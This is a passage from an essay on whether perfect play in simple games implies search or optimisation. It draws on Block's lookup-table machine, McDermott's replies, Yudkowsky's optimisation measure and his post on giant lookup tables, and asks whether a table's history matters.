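The rule player shows how such a theorem could fail. If the environments are counter games with piles of every size, the length limit removes the large tables but keeps the rule of three, which is short, plays perfectly and doesn't search. Altair's team gave a similar example, a policy that gets through any loop-free maze by following the left-hand wall. They wanted diverse environments so as to exclude policies like this.

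A more varied collection of games doesn't always force the player to search, however. Suppose the most counters a player may take at once changes from game to game. The player can still use one short rule for every game, which is to divide the pile by one more than this maximum and take the remainder. Forcing the player to search would require games with no common shortcut, and it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists.

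As of October 2026, nobody seems to have proved a full version of the conjecture or found a counterexample that settles it. Some researchers have recently studied world models instead. Classical results show that an optimal controller can work by tracking estimates of hidden facts, and researchers now want to prove that a competent controller must store predictive information. Such a proof would tell us little about checkers or the counter game, where the players can see the whole position. Even a proof that something inside a program matches the structure of its world wouldn't show that the program uses it to choose actions. To show such use in Leela, Jenner and colleagues had to alter its internal numbers.

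### Block's machine

Philosophers have used lookup tables to ask a related question about intelligence. Shannon, who had considered a dictionary of all chess positions, returned to the subject with John McCarthy in 1956. McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they thought a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses.

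The best-known version comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in that time and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then prints the next line.

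In another version, the programmers store one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each possible response, and so on. McDermott points out that game theorists call this a pure strategy. It gives the machine a move for every situation it could face, just as a complete checkers table would. Block calls the original version a string-searcher, but it searches only as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without weighing one reply against another.

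Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He therefore held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

One objection is that we could credit the programmers with any machine's intelligence. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever designed it. But any clever pun his machine produces is one that a programmer thought of and stored. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in his remark about Deep Blue.

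Block also describes a man called Jones playing chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without working anything out. A player that doesn't search may therefore be relying on a search happening somewhere else at the time, rather than an earlier one, because the grandmasters are thinking while Jones plays.

Block thinks his machine lacks intelligence because its processing is too simple, not because its answers came from other people, as these examples might suggest. In a footnote, he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, since its processing would be the same.

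Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, which is different from optimisation. A perfect table for the ten-counter game may have no thought at all, but it still scores six bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Block's argument doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's measure, because the measure isn't about thought. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser is closer to Block's view, since one program can meet it while another that behaves identically does not.

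*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, and that we don't need to consider its internal processes. Whether or not this reply works for conversation, it doesn't apply to a complete table for a game, because as long as the rules stay the same, the table's moves have no flaw for an opponent to notice.

### Does the size of the table matter?

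Block estimated that his machine would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He assumed 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences. McDermott allowed longer remarks and calculated that the judge could type about 10<sup>367</sup> different inputs in a single turn. With around 50 exchanges, his table has more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> entries.

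Block thought this didn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this adds a condition on internal processing, which concedes his main point. He also thought human minds might only postpone such an explosion, so the amended definition could exclude people.

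McDermott argued that a few tricks would barely shrink a table of this size. He used this to rule out the common assumption that a simple chatbot with somewhat more tricks could pass an hour-long test. Anyone who reduced the table to a practical size would have had to solve serious problems in artificial intelligence, and the result would no longer be the trivial machine that Block described.

People still make arguments from size. julianrdcosta's June 2026 blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* claims that even a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy couldn't build a true table of this kind.

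Tables are still possible for small games. Böck computed one for Connect Four, and a child could write one out for a game with ten counters. These tables exist, so we can ask how people filled them in. They could have calculated the entries, applied a rule they had proved, or guessed correctly.

### Filling a table by calculation

The historical claim best fits a table that someone has computed exhaustively. For the ten-counter game, we could run the search player on every pile from one to ten and write down its moves. It would follow 231 sequences in total, and we would never need to run it again.

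After the first two piles, each pile's value follows from those of the next two smaller piles, so a chain of simple logic gates could work out all ten values without ever choosing a move. Most people would probably still call this search, because each gate compares the results of the available moves.

McDermott used a construction like this against Block. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. In principle, a mechanical procedure could convert it into a conversation table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott regarded the table as an "optimized" version of the program, in the programmer's sense of code rearranged to run faster. He argued that if we credit the program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too.

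By the same reasoning, if the search player counts as an optimiser, so does the table player. But we can also make the table from the rule player, since the rule of three gives the same ten entries as long as it takes one counter in the lost positions. The table is therefore a precomputed version of both programs, and only one of them searches. If being an optimiser depended on search, the table would count as one when treated as a version of the search player, but not when treated as a version of the rule player. A search may have produced the table, but we can't tell from the table whether one did.

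### Finding a rule by proof

We can prove the rule of three without playing out any games, just by noticing that the player can always restore a multiple of three. Whether this involves search depends on whether we mean searching through moves or searching for ideas.

A computer could find a proof of any provable statement by listing every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a valid proof of that statement. This is search, though the candidates are possible proofs instead of moves. Checking a finished proof is different, because the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones.

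People don't find proofs by listing strings. One mathematician might try a dozen ideas before thinking of multiples of three, while another might see the answer immediately. Under Wentworth's definition, both mathematicians' problem-solving ability would probably count as search, because both can solve many kinds of problem. If search has to involve comparing candidates, the quicker mathematician may not have searched, or her brain may have searched without her noticing, as Yudkowsky thought Ord's had with the ten million identical bits.

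The rule of three therefore shows that nobody needs to have searched through the game. Somebody may still need to have solved a problem, but that claim is much less interesting because it means little more than that people usually have to think of a rule before they can use it.

### Filling a table at random

Yudkowsky considered accidental lookup tables in *GAZP vs. GLUT* in April 2008, six months before his post on measuring optimisation. The title stands for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table". A zombie here is something that behaves exactly like a person but isn't conscious. A table that reproduced everything a person would say, including remarks about consciousness, looks like an example.

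Almost every possible table would produce nonsense, so Yudkowsky asked how such an improbable one came to exist. He compared a table computed from a description of a human brain to a mobile phone, which can transmit a speech about consciousness without being conscious. If someone instead generated a huge number of random tables and picked one that sounded human, he thought the consciousness was probably in whatever did the picking.

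Yudkowsky then imagined a philosopher insisting that somebody drew the right table by pure chance. He replied that the improbability now came from the philosopher, who had chosen to describe such an unlikely case. He thought that a table really drawn by chance wouldn't be conscious. So his question about origins normally leads back to a mind, but he allowed chance as an exception.

The post is about consciousness, but the same question applies to a perfect game table. If 64 children each fill in the six important entries of a ten-counter table by tossing coins, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one table is perfect. A teacher who tests all the tables and keeps a perfect one has searched through whole tables. Without the teacher, one of the children might still play from a perfect table and keep winning, with no search for a good strategy in either the table or its history.

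Garrabrant could say that we are discussing this child only because we picked out the perfect table. But the same reply would work against every counterexample, since nobody can describe one without picking it out. Our choice of example also doesn't change what happened in the classroom. We can know that roughly one coin-tossed table in 64 is perfect without identifying any of them, so perfect play doesn't strictly require an earlier search.

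The more bits a perfect table requires, the less plausible luck is as an explanation. Suppose we find a table and, before checking it, think it equally likely that someone worked it out correctly or filled it in by tossing coins. Working it out always gives a perfect table and tossing coins does so once in 64 times, so if the table is perfect, the probability that someone worked it out is 64/65, or about 98 percent. If we had initially put that probability at one in a thousand, it would rise to only 6 percent, and luck would be the better explanation.

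Luck is not a plausible explanation for perfect play in checkers. Suppose a strategy had to choose correctly at only a million positions, and half of the available moves at each were good enough. A table of moves filled in at random would succeed about once in 10<sup>301,000</sup> attempts, so no realistic number of attempts would make success likely.

A high score doesn't always rule out luck, however, because someone can guess a rule instead of a whole table. With a million counters, a random table has a 1 in 2<sup>666,666</sup> chance of being perfect. But someone who decides to take remainders, and picks a divisor at random from two to ten, has a one in nine chance of picking three. The chance is so much higher because taking remainders was already a very good idea. That idea would still need an explanation, but it might have come from a mathematics lesson instead of a search.

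A similar disagreement came up in the comments on Wentworth's post. Alex Flint imagined setting his computer to wait a day and then take over many others through a security flaw. The computer would have a large effect on the world without a model or a plan. Eigil Rischel replied that hardly any computers would start out with such a program, and that to explain it we have to include the programmer. Flint pointed out that hardly any collections of atoms contain a programmer either. The attack program is much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to form by chance.

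Rischel's explanation is a much better guess about any complicated program we actually find, because people already exist and write programs and tables deliberately all the time. Flint is still right about matter arranging itself at random, and a perfect ten-counter table is far simpler than a person who could work one out.

### Can history separate two identical programs?

Suppose two table players have identical code and entries, but one was produced by an exhaustive calculation and the other by a lucky series of coin tosses. They will make the same moves against every opponent and fail in the same way if we change the game, so we cannot tell them apart by testing the programs.

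Yudkowsky's measure gives both strategies the same score, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes both programs. Block's footnote supports the same conclusion about intelligence. A definition that separated the two programs would have to refer to their past, so it couldn't be the kind Filan wanted, which people could apply just by reading the source code.

Some ordinary descriptions depend on a thing's past. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no shop or bank can detect it. Millidge's term "amortised" also depends on the past, so it fits the calculated table but not the lucky one. Both tables are optimal, but only the calculated one has been optimised, if "optimised" means that some process improved or selected it.

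How a table was made also matters before we have checked its entries. If we know that it came from a correct solver, we can trust it in positions we haven't tested. A coin-tossed table that is right in five positions still has only an even chance of being right in a sixth. We can also run the solver again for 20 counters and expect another perfect table, whereas tossing more coins would almost certainly give us a bad one.
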